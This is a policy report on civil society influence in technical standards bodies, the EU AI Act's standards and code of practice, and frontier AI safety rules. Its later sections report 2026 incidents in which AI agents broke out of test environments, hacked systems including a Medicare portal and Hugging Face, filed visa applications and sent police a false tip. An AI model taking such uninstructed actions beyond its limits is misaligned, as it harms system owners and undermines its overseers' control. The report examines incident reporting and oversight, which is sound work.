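Staff time costs more than fees for any organisation that stays long enough to gain influence. Copy protection took W3C about four years, IEEE 7000 took five and Do Not Track more than seven. Even a fifth of one American specialist's salary would probably exceed $12,900. Some participants in a workshop that OHCHR ran with the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies and civil society, said that bodies which are open in principle still exclude civil society through their culture, their complexity and the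 hours they demand. The workshop's rules kept speakers anonymous, so it is unclear how many spoke from experience. Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory do not say how much WITNESS spent on C2PA.

The available attendance figures show who can afford to come. In IETF data from 2021, 38.9% of meeting participants were from the United States and 9.7% were from China, the next largest group. None of the W3C bodies with published data in 2022 had anyone from Africa, Central America or South America. Women made up 15% of IETF participants by one estimate, and 27% of participants in ITU's standards study groups in 2022 and 2023.

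These figures don't separate civil society from industry. OHCHR asked standards bodies to publish participation data by type of organisation, and until they do, nobody can say whether civil society's share is rising. The EU funds a few consumer, labour and environmental organisations to take part in European standard-setting.

### What the UN and governments asked for

OHCHR found in 2023 that most standards bodies had no clear commitment to human rights and no staff dedicated to the subject. Impact assessments were exceptions, and nobody systematically checked what standards did to people after publication. Its recommendations were fairly concrete:

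- screen proposed standards at the start and assess the risky ones;
- publish working documents, minutes and lists of participants free of charge;
- cut or waive fees and pay for travel;
- monitor the effects of standards in use, and provide a remedy where they cause harm.

It also asked governments to help civil society take part independently, and suggested that standards bodies create a way to appeal decisions that break their own human rights commitments. No standards body had one at the time. C2PA has since narrowed its existing appeals.

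In October 2024 the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of 41 governments, issued the *FOC Joint Statement on Technical Standards and Human Rights in Digital Technologies*. The coalition urged standards bodies to lower barriers, enforce codes of conduct and support civil society, and urged companies and other participants not to propose or back standards that damage human rights.

The statement's language is weaker than OHCHR's. Help for civil society is to be "voluntary", and standards bodies should consider human rights "where applicable and within their respective mandates", so a reluctant body could easily decline. The statement includes no funding figure or deadline, although 41 governments could easily have paid for some flights for civil society participants. So far it has mainly been useful as something to cite, much like C2PA's principles.

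### Which bodies have acted

The European telecoms body ETSI has one of the more practical plans for considering human rights in standards work. In late 2025 its staff were preparing a proposal for three checkpoints: when members approve a new project, when a draft matures and just before publication. At each one, participants would ask whether the work was likely to affect human rights and, if so, consult experts before going on. OHCHR listed the process among good practices in July 2026 but called it exploratory.

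ITU has moved more slowly and in public. Several governments and the EU proposed a human rights checklist, which ITU's standards advisory group discussed at length in January 2026. According to ITU, some delegations objected that technical work should stay within its mandate and that assessing human rights was a matter for states. Draft guidelines were nevertheless open for comment by July. OHCHR staff were collecting the comments, and they also helped ITU write a survey of what its study group chairs knew about human rights. Their involvement is the clearest link between the 2023 report and a change under way.

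Elsewhere there have mostly been statements and meetings. In the Seoul Statement of 2025, ISO, IEC and ITU agreed that international standards should take account of human rights throughout the life of an AI system. *Further Aligning W3C's Program of Technical Work with Human Rights*, a position paper by Appelquist and de Vries for W3C's Advisory Board, makes proposals that bind no working group. The European Commission, OHCHR and ITU ran a seminar in April 2026 that drew about 100 live participants, according to IEEE's *Seminar on Human Rights and ICT Standardisation*. OHCHR's *Making technical standards work for humanity* (2025) leaves each standards body to adapt the advice to its own work.

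None of these measures lowers fees or pays for travel. A checkpoint could make engineers stop and think, but ETSI's would rely on existing participants to notice that a standard might harm people who aren't taking part.

### Does taking part lend legitimacy?

Some critics think civil society organisations should stay out of standards bodies, because a body can point to their presence as proof that it considered human rights, even if its powerful members had already made the decision or later ignored the advice.

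C2PA offers some support for the idea that civil society members can lend credibility to a standards body. Its charter lets the consortium use a member's name and logo to show membership. Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory themselves warn that non-binding guidance can serve "to suggest that human rights concerns have already been addressed", without real changes to products. In September 2023 OHCHR recommended C2PA's harms assessment as an example for other standards bodies, citing WITNESS's submission as its source. Four months later, version 2.0 ended self-signing, which the task force had listed as a way to help small news outlets. OHCHR's recommendation was reasonable as praise for the process, but a reader could easily have taken it as praise for the standard.

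The usual argument for taking part is that an organisation that stays away leaves no record and makes no allies. C2PA supports the point about records. The consortium meets in private, and without the tables that WITNESS helped to write, outsiders would have found it much harder to learn that ending self-signing harmed a group it had promised to consider. Do Not Track supports the point about allies. Brookman and Doty worked on it until it failed, and both now help to run the W3C work on Global Privacy Control. They might have reached those roles without that experience, but they would have known fewer of the people involved and less about what had gone wrong.

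Both arguments are stronger in a closed consortium than in an open body. Gurshabad Grover could review Verisign's draft on a public mailing list without joining anything, and anyone can still read his objections there. An organisation must join C2PA to get the same hearing, and C2PA can then use the organisation's name.

A civil society member's influence depends largely on whether it can criticise the standard without leaving. EFF resigned from W3C in a public letter and lost its vote. WITNESS published its report on the surveillance risks of Content Credentials in July 2026, and C2PA still listed WITNESS as a member that November. But the report covered a specification that C2PA had already published. A member that found a dangerous feature in an unpublished draft would need permission to tell anyone outside C2PA.

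## The European Union's AI standards and code of practice

The committee that writes the EU's AI standards has secrecy rules much like C2PA's. Members should not pass working documents to outsiders or reveal who else attended meetings. Unlike C2PA's specification, which binds only the companies that adopt it, the committee's standards can gain legal effect across the EU.

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess students. It sets separate duties for companies that develop general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021, is writing the standards for high-risk systems. Independent experts wrote a code of practice for general-purpose models in 2024 and 2025. Civil society organisations took part in both efforts.

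### How a standard gains legal effect

The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system (the company that puts it on the market under its own name) to reduce the system's risks to an acceptable level, but doesn't define that level. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to work out the details in harmonised standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. A provider that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the requirements they cover, but only after the Commission cites them in the Official Journal.

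Providers may prove compliance without following the standards, but most firms will find that impractical, according to researchers in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. Most providers will also assess their own systems without an outside inspector, so the standard will be the closest thing to an independent benchmark for many products.

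The EU has used harmonised standards since the 1980s for requirements such as how easily a toy may catch fire. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that the AI standards are the only harmonised standards that must also cover fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. Engineers can measure how fast a toy burns, but there is no agreed test for how much discrimination is acceptable in a hiring tool.

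A JTC 21 working group writes each draft. National standards bodies from 34 countries, including some outside the EU such as the United Kingdom and Türkiye, then collect comments and vote in a "public enquiry". A second, formal vote normally follows. Commission officials attend the meetings as observers, and the Commission then decides whether to cite the standard. It can refuse a text that protects people badly, but it can't rewrite one. Governments and the European Parliament can object to a standard even after the Commission has cited it.

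### Access without a vote

Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's law on standardisation, requires the European standards bodies to help small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers take part in their work. Four organisations qualify for EU funding under Annex III of the regulation. The European Commission described their funding and their role in the AI standards work in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

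| Organisation | Whom it represents | Average yearly EU grant | Role in JTC 21 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small businesses | €1.65 million | Chairs the working group on risk and quality management |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work |
| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

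The grants pay for work on all kinds of standards, so only part of the money goes to AI. Still, no other standards body in this report offers outside groups both a legal right to take part and public money to do it, and non-profits at W3C have neither.

The four organisations can't vote, however. National delegations vote, after settling their positions in committees at home, and a company with offices in several countries can join several of those committees. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, quotes an anonymous expert who saw people from seven countries voice similar opinions. They turned out to have "the same line manager". Outsiders can't check this account, but Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, described a milder version on the record. The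 report also found that Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. A head of delegation has to present the position agreed at home, but can influence the discussion that produces it.

The Annex III organisations' right to take part in European standards work also doesn't extend to the AI committee run by ISO and IEC. By late 2024, more than a third of JTC 21's projects closely resembled that committee's texts, so some of the wording the organisations debate in Europe was drafted in meetings they had no automatic right to attend.

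### The task group on inclusiveness

JTC 21 created its Inclusiveness task group in January 2023, on the initiative of SBS and ETUC. An ETUC representative chairs it, with a co-chair from ANEC. It meets monthly, and its members include the Commission, some civil society organisations and a few companies. The group has published a newsletter since January 2024, advised working groups on good practice and surveyed the committee's members.

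It is the closest thing JTC 21 has to a harms group, but it works on who takes part and does not review drafts for harm. Anyone who wants a draft to protect a particular right has to raise this in the working group writing it. ANEC, Equinet (a network of national equality bodies) and the children's rights organisation 5Rights all do so. ETUC has its own task force, which met on 13 June 2025 to prepare comments on two drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*. The working documents are confidential, so outsiders can't tell which comments changed the drafts.

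### Counting the members

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the committee's members, and the committee's secretariat did not answer Corporate Europe Observatory's request for one. The campaign group instead searched LinkedIn and other public pages, and found 143 people who said they took part or whom others named as participants.

| Background | People | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
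| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The campaigners added the first two rows and reported that 55% of members represented corporate interests. They saw no reason to expect bias in such a sample, but it seems likely to over-represent consultants, who have more reason than most people to advertise their committee work on LinkedIn.

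The task group ran its own survey in spring 2025 and received 146 replies from 195 eligible members. The Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts in this survey. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) warns that the replies may not be representative.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. If the campaigners had counted consultants as independents, companies would have made up only 38% of their sample. Whether a consultant is independent depends on the client, and consultants don't have to name their clients. The Commission's grouping also doesn't show civil society's own share, the most useful figure for judging influence.

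The national committees that vote on the standards are less balanced. Corporate Europe Observatory found that civil society made up about 4% of the French AI committee and two of the 89 members of the British one. An official on one national committee estimated that about twenty people actually followed the work and at most five wrote the text, so a committee's membership is a poor guide to who does the drafting.

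In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission allowed rules with legal effect to be written in secret. It wanted the Commission to publish committee members' affiliations and make consultants declare their clients. The Commission replied that it didn't hold the affiliations, and that its usual conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups would exclude the AI companies whose knowledge the committee needs. It also refused to release preparatory documents, to protect the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell their standards. On 25 November 2026 the Ombudsman found no maladministration but suggested ways the Commission could press standards bodies to be more open (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

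### Risk to the company or risk to people

Large American technology companies wanted JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an existing standard for managing AI inside an organisation, as the quality management standard for the AI Act. Under ISO's approach, risk means risk to the organisation, so a company could weigh the danger to people's rights against its own opportunities for profit. An expert who sat on both committees called this inappropriate.

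The argument delayed work on quality management by more than a year. The Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable, citing "foundational differences" in the understanding of risk. JTC 21 then wrote a new standard, EN 18286. CEN and CENELEC may still adopt the ISO text as an ordinary European standard, but companies that follow it will gain no presumption of compliance.

The same distinction appears in CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft companion standard numbered prEN 18228. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and its scope states that the document is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". For people affected by AI systems, this is the most valuable change in the JTC 21 record.

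### What changed in the risk management draft

The working group finished an earlier version of the risk management draft in December 2025. ETUC summarised that version in the February newsletter, when a revised scope was awaiting approval. Comparing the summary with the scope published in May 2026 shows what changed, although the summary may not follow the earlier wording exactly.

| | As ETUC described it, February 2026 | Scope of the May 2026 draft |
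| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerable people | "explicit considerations of the needs for vulnerable people" | No mention |
| Who or what may suffer | "individuals, organisations, markets and society at large" | The "health, safety and fundamental rights" of people |
| Acceptable risk | Methods for deciding whether the measures taken achieve an acceptable level of risk | Providers must set objective criteria, but the standard "does not specify acceptable risk levels" |

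Dropping organisations and markets helps the people the Act is meant to protect, since a provider can no longer cite its own losses. Dropping society at large may hurt them, because some harms are hard to describe as a violation of any one person's rights. If a system slightly distorts an election, for example, the damage is spread over millions of voters.

The clauses after the scope could still cover vulnerable people, and the Act requires providers to consider children and other vulnerable groups regardless of what is in the standard. The change matters more for its effect on engineers who read the first page to learn what the job involves.

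The last row of the table matters most in practice. The provider chooses its own criteria, as with the thresholds in IEEE 7000, but must write them down before judging its system. Annex C of the draft covers fundamental rights and includes a section on deciding when an interference with a right is acceptable. CEN and CENELEC labelled the annex "informative" (non-normative), so providers may disregard its advice on choosing criteria for risks to people's rights, though they must have such criteria.

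The main criticism of IEEE 7000 is that a company can follow every step and still do harm. Kris Shrishak, who took part in standard-setting for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, says the same is true here. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21 at the time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a focus on process makes an outcome harder to enforce.

The Commission has grounds for asking for more, because its checklist for AI standards calls for clear wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices and for reproducible tests that can show compliance objectively. A threshold that each provider picks for itself fits badly with both. A dozen officials reviewed every draft in February 2025, and one of their main complaints was about the level of detail in the technical requirements. The risk management draft may change again after the public enquiry, which in Germany ran until 11 November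 2026. DIN sold the German edition, *AI Risk Management* (2026), from €173.40.

### Late standards and a later law

JTC 21 missed its first deadline, in April 2025, and a second in August. In October, CEN and CENELEC agreed to speed up publication by skipping the formal vote on drafts that passed the public enquiry and dealing with the comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They called the measure exceptional and temporary.

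The shortcut disadvantaged organisations without a vote, because comments are their main tool and a company could gain legal protection from a text before anyone had answered them. But the first important draft to go through the enquiry, on quality management, failed because too few national bodies voted for it and those that did represented too small a share of the population. The enquiry brought in 1,288 comments, and the working group set aside five days in London in March 2026 to settle the disputed ones. If the draft had narrowly passed, all the comments would have been put off until after publication. The national delegations thus forced the committee to answer them first, which the Annex III organisations could not have done alone.

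The delay also changed the Act. In mid-2026 the EU postponed the rules for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as machinery to August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists missing standards as one of the official reasons. Raposo, who considers the Act's demands excessive, argued in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendments were mostly cosmetic and that Brussels had "only bought (itself) more time".

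Some participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology companies may have slowed the work on purpose because they preferred ISO's standards. They offered no proof, and writing the first product standards on fundamental rights would have been slow anyway. CEN published the quality management standard in October 2026. The other standards the Commission requested were still in development then, and the one on human oversight and transparency was forecast for the end of May 2027, about six months before the postponed rules apply.

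### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

The Commission had not asked for standards on general-purpose models by October 2026. The Act provided for a code of practice as a quicker alternative. All developers of these models have duties on documentation and copyright. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, those that could spread widely through society.

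The Commission's AI Office opened the drafting to anyone with a relevant interest. It received 430 submissions, and almost 1,000 organisations and individuals asked to take part. The office divided them into four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and company governance. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs ran the groups, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. Participants commented on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The chairs decided what to change and nobody voted, so a company could not gain influence by joining through several countries, as it can at JTC 21.

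Model developers also had the advantage of meeting the chairs in dedicated workshops that other participants didn't attend. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German campaign group, later argued that big technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages from early on", as quoted in Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions*. The chairs needed to learn from developers which tests were feasible, but they could have published what the developers asked for so that others could respond.

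### How discrimination left the compulsory list

The dispute over fundamental rights centred on which risks every developer of a highly capable model would have to assess.

| Version | Risks that every such developer must assess | Treatment of discrimination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; AI that automates AI research; manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Compulsory |
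| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyberattacks; the same weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation | On a second list, for possible consideration |
| Final text, July 2025 | The same four | An example of a risk that developers must consider when they look for further systemic risks |

A week after the third draft came out, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) objected to the shorter list. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) pointed out that the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, and that the Act's preamble names discrimination and privacy among its examples.

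The Act also supports the opposite view. Its definition covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A small, old model can reject job applicants because of their names, while only a very capable one could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. On this reading, the rules for high-risk systems are a better place to deal with discrimination. Bengio and his fellow chair Nuria Oliver had defended the project similarly, saying it would make developers reduce risks they were "uniquely placed to address". But a developer that trains a biased model passes the bias on to every company that builds on it, and the high-risk rules, which the EU had expected to apply from August 2026, now start later. The delay makes CDT's objection look stronger.

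The final text partly reversed this change. A signatory must run a structured search for other systemic risks, covering five broad types of risk that include risks to fundamental rights. The developer then decides whether each risk it finds counts as systemic. It must therefore look for large-scale discrimination, but it must fully assess the four listed risks regardless of what the search finds. CDT and others had asked for more than this, and the published drafts don't show whose comments led to the compromise.

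### Who signed and what the AI Office enforces

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral had signed the code by the time the duties took effect in August 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, complaining that the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the Act. Rights groups made the opposite complaint, that the code left out part of the law.

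The code is voluntary, but the AI Office enforces the Act. The office's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and the postponement for high-risk systems did not change that date (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). The office can demand documents and test models, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that signs the code can use it to show compliance, but is not presumed to comply. One that refuses to sign has to show that its own measures are adequate. Meta therefore still has to assess systemic risks, and has to persuade the AI Office of its method without relying on the code.

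### Separating the law from the participants

The four tests give different results for the two texts.

| Test | AI standards | Code of practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did normative text change? | Yes. Risk came to mean harm to people, but the advice on rights is non-normative. | Yes, mostly for the worse on discrimination, with a partial recovery in the final text |
| Did civil society cause it? | Partly at most. The Commission's ruling was decisive. | Possibly for the recovery, but the evidence is only that it followed the complaints |
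| Did it last? | Too early to say, with most of the standards unfinished | The list has survived into the enforcement period, but harmonised standards could replace it |
| Did products follow? | Not yet, since the rules for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 | Most leading Western developers signed, which shows commitment but not safer models |

The dispute over the definition of risk comes closest to isolating the effect of the law, because ISO's committee and JTC 21 worked on the same subject with some of the same experts. According to the expert who sat on both, nobody at ISO challenged the definition until people saw it "in a regulatory frame" in Europe. ISO kept the company-centred wording in a voluntary standard, but the wording failed in Europe, where a regulator would have to accept it. Civil society was better represented at JTC 21 than at ISO, so participation may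 also have contributed. But the Commission's refusal would have blocked ISO/IEC 42001 even if no consumer or labour organisation had attended.

Participants in JTC 21 seem to have mattered most before the Commission made a decision. Commission officials can only reject or comment on what a working group gives them, whereas ANEC has experts in every group who can spot a weak clause months earlier. This explanation is plausible but hard to prove, because the evidence is confidential. SBS chairs the working group on risk, but that doesn't settle the matter either, since small AI companies may want lighter rules as much as large ones do.

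The code is a clearer example of participation with limited power. Hundreds of organisations could comment, and CDT could quote the Act to support its position, but the requirement to assess discrimination did not return. The chairs could interpret the Act differently, and nobody outside the Commission could make them reconsider.

Legal force also limits what participants can win. The risk management draft lost its reference to society at large, which is not part of the Act's list of health, safety and fundamental rights. Requests that went beyond the Act were easy to refuse in both processes, so civil society's biggest opportunity came earlier, while legislators were still writing the Act.

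Because the EU's AI standards are tied to the law, JTC 21's delay helped to postpone people's legal protection by sixteen months. Late documents from the other standards bodies in this report, such as W3C and C2PA, have never had this effect. Someone rejected by a biased hiring system in early 2027 will have to rely on older anti-discrimination and data protection laws, and may never learn that an AI system was involved.

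## What the record implies for frontier AI safety standards

Outside the EU, developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) write most of their own safety rules. In 2026, several disclosed that their AI agents, programs that pursue a goal on a computer with little supervision, had broken into or misused other people's systems. Most of the owners of those systems were not the developers' customers, and none had a part in writing the rules, so the incidents are a good test of what a harms group could achieve.

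### Four sources of rules

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and its member companies run it. It lists five workstreams: biology, cyber, nuclear, AI security, and the "frontier frameworks" in which companies describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. None is for civil society or for people harmed by the members' products. The Forum's publications include papers on risk thresholds, third-party assessments and, in February 2026, advanced cyber risks. These are reports, so they don't bind companies. Members also share information on threats and vulnerabilities with each other, but that exchange doesn't include the owner of a server that an AI agent has entered.

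The US government contributes mainly through a centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2026 the centre was renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being President Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) promises voluntary guidelines to inform "industry-led" standards for agents. Anyone could comment on agent security until 9 March and on a paper about agents' identity until 2 April, but NIST decides what to do with the comments. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised institutions that engaging early might let them shape standards before they influenced procurement and supervision. WITNESS's experience at C2PA supports that advice. But both deadlines had passed before most of the year's incidents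 became public, so few commenters could have cited those incidents as evidence.

CAISI is also weak. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent leader. It has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others think the connection could bring it more prominence and money.

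The third source is the AI committee of ISO and IEC, where national standards bodies vote. Its best-known text is ISO/IEC 42001, the company-centred management standard that the European Commission rejected for the AI Act. It requires a company to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society. But the company makes the assessment itself, much as it would under IEEE 7000, and no separate group checks the committee's drafts for harm.

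Groups that maintain protocols for agents are the fourth source. Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI models to outside tools and data, and in December 2025 gave it to a new foundation within the Linux Foundation, which also hosts C2PA. Anyone may propose a change in public, and a small group of maintainers decides. Under the 2025 specification, a person SHOULD always be able to refuse an agent's use of a tool, but the word "SHOULD" allows a developer with a good reason to leave that person out.

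| | Who decides | Who looks for harm | Main result so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Expert workstreams on catastrophic risks | Shared vocabulary and thresholds, binding on nobody |
| CAISSI and NIST | The agency, after public comment | Agency staff | Voluntary guidance, including a broad definition of an agent incident |
| ISO/IEC's AI committee | National standards bodies | Each company that adopts the standard | A management standard that auditors can certify |
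| MCP | The protocol's maintainers | Mostly people working on security | Advice to keep a person in charge of tools |

### What California's law does with standards

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, refers to standards without naming any. It requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that describes their approach to "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" (archived in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). ISO/IEC 42001 and the Frontier Model Forum's reports could both qualify. A developer could arguably also comply by stating that it had considered them and preferred its own methods.

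The developer must then comply with its framework, so the law binds companies to rules they wrote themselves. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. The legislature's findings describe such frameworks as an existing industry practice that major developers had adopted voluntarily. The companies' practice thus entered the law without passing through a standards body where an outsider could have objected.

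*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from ARI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, argues that a federal law should let agencies start formal standard-setting and require companies to meet the resulting standards. This would resemble the EU's arrangement and share its main weakness, which is that it depends on the standards being ready on time.

Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting if its requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that chooses to follow the designated document instead breaks state law if it fails to meet those requirements. Voluntary federal guidance could therefore become enforceable without Congress acting, although developers would presumably opt in only if it saved them trouble.

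### The incidents

The intrusions were mostly small, and the delays in reporting them caused much of the anger. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI told the government a month after discovering the breach, in an email to a general public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

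OpenAI handled another case better. When its agents escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it published a technical report and let the independent evaluator METR investigate. White, in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*, reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer later apologised before members of parliament for the company's conduct in Australia and described new internal measures.

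Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that one of Anthropic's test models filed 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website, 19 of them in August. The department processed none of them. An Anthropic model also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The incidents involved no hacking of the agencies. Anthropic found them in late September and told the State Department on 8 October.

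### How far the earlier cases apply

Developers write most frontier safety rules, as they do at C2PA, and people outside the companies bear some of the harm. Developers can also ignore guidance as easily as browser makers could. But frontier AI differs from these cases in four ways, some of which would let a harms group do more and others less.

Safety standards mostly govern conduct, while most of the specifications in the earlier cases exist to make products work together. A model works just as well after its developer hides an incident, so developers lack the usual commercial reason to comply with a voluntary safety rule. The thin record of IEEE 7000 suggests that this matters a lot. One advantage is that a new reporting deadline would not break existing products, which is often why engineers refuse late changes.

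Agent protocols are the exception, because they concern compatibility. A protocol could require each agent to identify the organisation running it, so that the owner of an affected system knew whom to call. NIST is working on related questions, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) is the second post in its series on how agents prove who they are and what they may do. But an agent that has left its assigned task may also stop using the protocol. An identifier that named the agent's user would also expose every user in order to catch a few, as the IETF's human rights group warned about labelled messages.

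Confidentiality severely limits what outsiders can investigate. The researchers who found the battery leak only had to read Firefox's source code, while the best evidence about an agent's escape is in its developer's logs. Governments also withhold information. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not released a voluntary testing framework it had finished in August. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised summaries, beginning in January 2027. Some of this secrecy is justified, since a full account of a biological weapons test could help somebody make a weapon. But a harms group without access would have to argue from press reports, and METR could examine the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI agreed.

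The pace of AI development favours short documents that one body can issue quickly. C2PA's harms tables date from June 2024, and AI developers have released several generations of models since. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe fears that AI able to train a more powerful successor on its own could arrive as early as next summer, though they reject the conclusion that policy is pointless. A consensus process that waited to resolve every objection could finish after the systems it covered were obsolete. But a faster process gives outsiders less time to read drafts, and they usually have fewer staff to do so.

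The possible scale of a failure is the best argument for binding rules in advance. Volunteers in Prague could study status code 451 after its release because each wrongly blocked page did limited damage. Loss of control of an AI system could do too much damage for researchers to wait and study it afterward. Scale has also made legislators willing to act, which advocates at W3C and the IETF could rarely count on. But laws written for catastrophes can miss smaller harms, as the reporting rules show.

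### One rule in five forms

A harms group could propose this rule: "A developer MUST tell the owner of an affected system, and the government, within 72 hours of discovering that its AI agent has acted on that system without instruction." New York and Illinois have chosen the same limit for their own laws. The month OpenAI took would have been about ten times that limit.

Much of the rule already exists as guidance. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, the last three of which are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. It also advises developers to open a channel for outsiders to report incidents, which might have helped in several of the 2026 cases.

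The most useful part is the definition of a "control incident". One occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, whether or not this affects anybody outside or causes any damage. Near-misses have a definition too. But "uninstructed" leaves out an agent that obeys a malicious instruction planted in something it reads. Engineers have good reason to treat that as a different kind of failure, though a harms group would probably have noticed that the owner of a damaged system would want to be told in either case.

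Security journalists covered the practices widely. Townsend's *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (2026) summarised all five stages, from preparation to reporting. Parnes complained in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026) that the practices leave victims exposed. C2PA's record supports this complaint to some extent, because tool makers could override its privacy guidance and still comply. Companies under as much scrutiny as OpenAI will probably follow the reporting advice for a while, but a developer has much less reason to follow it if nobody has noticed its incident.

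Somebody could ask NIST in a review comment to add the 72-hour limit. An AI company could answer that the timing of a notice depends on its contracts and its investigation, just as Verisign's engineer answered Grover's review by calling the main problem a "local matter". OpenAI waited to finish its internal investigation before telling Australia, and has since admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

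That admission would make the comment stronger than Grover's. Reviewers have had the most success when they could show a specific failure and an easy fix, as the battery researchers did. A comment that cited the Medicare email and proposed one sentence might well get a SHOULD into the guidance, though a MUST is much less likely because the whole document is voluntary.

None of the four sources of rules gives an outsider anything like W3C's formal objection, which must be answered. ISO comes closest, because its committees have to deal with the comments that national bodies submit with their votes, but a civil society organisation would first have to persuade its own country's delegation. If the Frontier Model Forum had a formal objection procedure, members would at least have to write down why they would not accept a deadline, and journalists could quote the answer.

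An objection alone would probably not get the rule adopted. Google's objection to the W3C privacy group's charter mattered because W3C depended on Google. Services Australia, the agency behind the breached portal, would be a sympathetic objector, but OpenAI does not depend on it. Developers could also leave the disputed text out of the standard and carry on, as Chrome did with Topics.

Timely incident reporting could be a condition of certification, so that an auditor could refuse a certificate to a company that reports late. ISO/IEC 42001 has a control on communicating incidents, but it calls for a plan to inform *users* of the AI system. That leaves out the Australian government, which wasn't using the agent that entered its portal. Changing "users" to "anyone affected" would greatly widen the group to be notified, though companies could still leave out the control if they justified doing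 so.

Checking that a developer reports incidents would be harder than checking a camera for C2PA's conformance programme, because testing the finished model can't show this. An auditor would need to compare the company's logs with the notices it sent. A company that monitors its agents badly would find fewer incidents and appear safer, so the certificate would have to cover the monitoring too. The voluntary practices include validating monitors and working with independent external auditors.

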